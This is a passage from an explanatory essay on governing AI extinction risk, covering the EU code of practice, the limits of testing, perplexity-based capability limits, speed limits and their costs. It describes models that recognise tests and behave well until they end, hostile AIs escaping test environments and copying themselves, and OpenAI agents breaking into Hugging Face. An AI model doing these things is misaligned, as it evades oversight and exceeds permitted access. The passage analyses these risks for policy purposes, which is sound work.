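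The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code must also look for other serious risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. As Chin explains, they can consider how quickly the harm would happen, whether it would set off further harm and how hard it would be to reverse.

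This classification by effect gives companies a reason to investigate a danger that nobody has listed. They still have to think of the danger first, and they have an incentive not to find too many. The code also tells them to include open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour rather than a particular ability.

Open-ended testing can find behaviour that is fairly common. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, the chance that it never does so in 1,000 independent tests is

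0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent.

If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 uses, and a million people use it once each, it will do it about 1,000 times. Testers are more likely to catch such rare behaviour if they run more tests and choose situations likely to provoke it. More tests would not help much against a model that recognised them and behaved well until they were over.

Testers can also observe what a model does but miss the consequences. If an AI invented a refrigerant that destroyed ozone 20 kilometres up, a company testing it in a kitchen would not discover the damage. Chemists would have to study the refrigerant, perhaps for years, to find such an effect.

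People could instead ask the AI to search for extinction methods so that they could prepare defences. But a successful search would produce a dangerous document. Urbina's drug-discovery software produced its list of toxic molecules within hours, while making and distributing treatments for thousands of new poisons would take far longer. Searching might be worth the risk for dangers that people could block quickly, such as software flaws, but it might be safer not to search for methods that have no quick defence.

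Evaluators can also watch for steps that many methods have in common. Whatever it planned to do later, a hostile AI would probably need to get out of its test environment, copy itself, earn money or gain control of machines. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned about "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. Banks and data centres could look for such agents without knowing their goals. OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models after its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The escape was a good enough reason to pause, even without proof that the agents could kill anyone.

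Watching for steps that many methods share offers less protection against a method that needs few resources. It also fails if people give the AI money and machines, as they might if it seemed to be doing ordinary work.

### Limiting what AI can do

Another approach is to limit how capable AI becomes, so that nobody has to guess what a superintelligence would discover. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Part of their reasoning is that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This argument does not depend on any particular extinction method.

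Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not.

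They suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed it as a shared measure eight days earlier. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A language model learns in pre-training to predict the next piece of a text. If it gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N pieces that actually come next, its *loss* is

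loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and its perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing between four equally likely pieces each time. If it always gave the correct piece 1/2, its perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Researchers can calculate this measure for any text without knowing which abilities to test. It also shows how fast models have been improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so the figures may not show how fast models have improved at predicting other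 kinds of text.

### Why perplexity may be a poor limit

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. But he also objects, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

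Models with the same pre-training loss can differ greatly in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, the model that guessed where Alexander's photographs came from. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of AI capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

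Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning applies especially to methods nobody has thought of. In pre-training, a model mostly learns to predict what people have written, but in reinforcement learning it can earn a reward for any action that works, including one nobody expected, as the evolved radio did. A limit that led companies to use more reinforcement learning could therefore make their models more likely to find surprising methods, even if their perplexity stayed the same.

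Developers could game a limit on perplexity by making a capable model score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, one Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect that developers could find subtler ones.

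How much would a limit on perplexity slow AI down? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models that anyone can download. Models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52 percent of the speed of the best downloadable models. If the same held elsewhere, a year's progress under a limit would take about

1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9 years.

The plausible range for this estimate is 16 to 34 months. Ivanov thinks the estimate might not apply to the leading companies, which might improve the later stages of training much faster if a limit left them no other way to make progress.

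Companies could also keep discovering better training techniques without using them, so progress could jump if the limit loosened or one company broke it. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict the search for such techniques too. They think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support a perplexity limit under a reasonable independent referee, because even an imperfect limit would gain time and could lead to better rules.

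Even a perfect measure of capability would leave two problems. Nobody knows how capable an AI has to be to find an extinction method, so a limit on capability could be far too loose or needlessly strict. A limit on each model's capability also would not restrict the number of copies. Karnofsky imagined hundreds of millions of AIs no more capable than human workers, and he still thought they could defeat humanity.

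### Limiting the speed

Governments and companies could also control how fast capabilities grow. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, on the day of OpenAI's proposal, Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Two weeks might be enough to discover that a model is misbehaving, but probably not to understand a new kind of threat and build a defence against it.

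The SAFE AI Act would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. The act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at the 2026 rate, it would drop by about 0.23 in those 18 months, compared with less than 0.1 between 2022 and early 2026. The government might then be trying to slow systems very different from the ones the act's drafters had in mind.

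Slower AI development would give people more time to understand AI's discoveries and build defences, though it would help much less if companies used the time only to prepare a faster start.

### What limits would cost

Limits on AI would also delay its benefits. OpenAI writes that advanced AI could speed up the development of medicines, strengthen critical infrastructure and help solve scientific problems that have gone unsolved for generations. Altman and Brockman want limits, but they also think it is essential to keep building smarter AI.

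A rough calculation shows how the costs and benefits might compare. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI beyond the limit would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so a year's delay costs 6 million lives. The world has about 8 billion people. Counting only them, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

6 million / 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

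The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, so the delay would have to remove about a fifth of that risk to be worthwhile. The median expert put the risk at 3 percent, so removing a fortieth of it would be enough. People who also count future generations would accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk, but those who expect AI to cure most diseases soon would want a larger reduction.

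People may not have to give up all the benefits of AI. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) proposed hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI systems, and argued that people could still gain enormously from systems they could understand and control. For example, medicines might come from specialised programs. But OpenAI's protein designs came from a general model working with specialised ones, so a strict limit on general models might also slow the development of medicines.

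Another objection is that limits could put whoever ignores them ahead. OpenAI says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", which is why Altman and Brockman want rules that all companies share. If careful companies stopped while a reckless one continued, the people least able to control superintelligence might be the first to build it. A shared limit prevents this only if others can detect and stop violations.

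Limits would also weaken the search for new defences. A company that stopped improving its models might fail to discover a vaccine or detector that would have saved lives. This objection to limits is strong if the main danger comes from people with widely available AI, because they might catch up while defenders waited. It is much weaker if the main danger is the most advanced AI itself, because defenders would be relying on the system they needed protection from.
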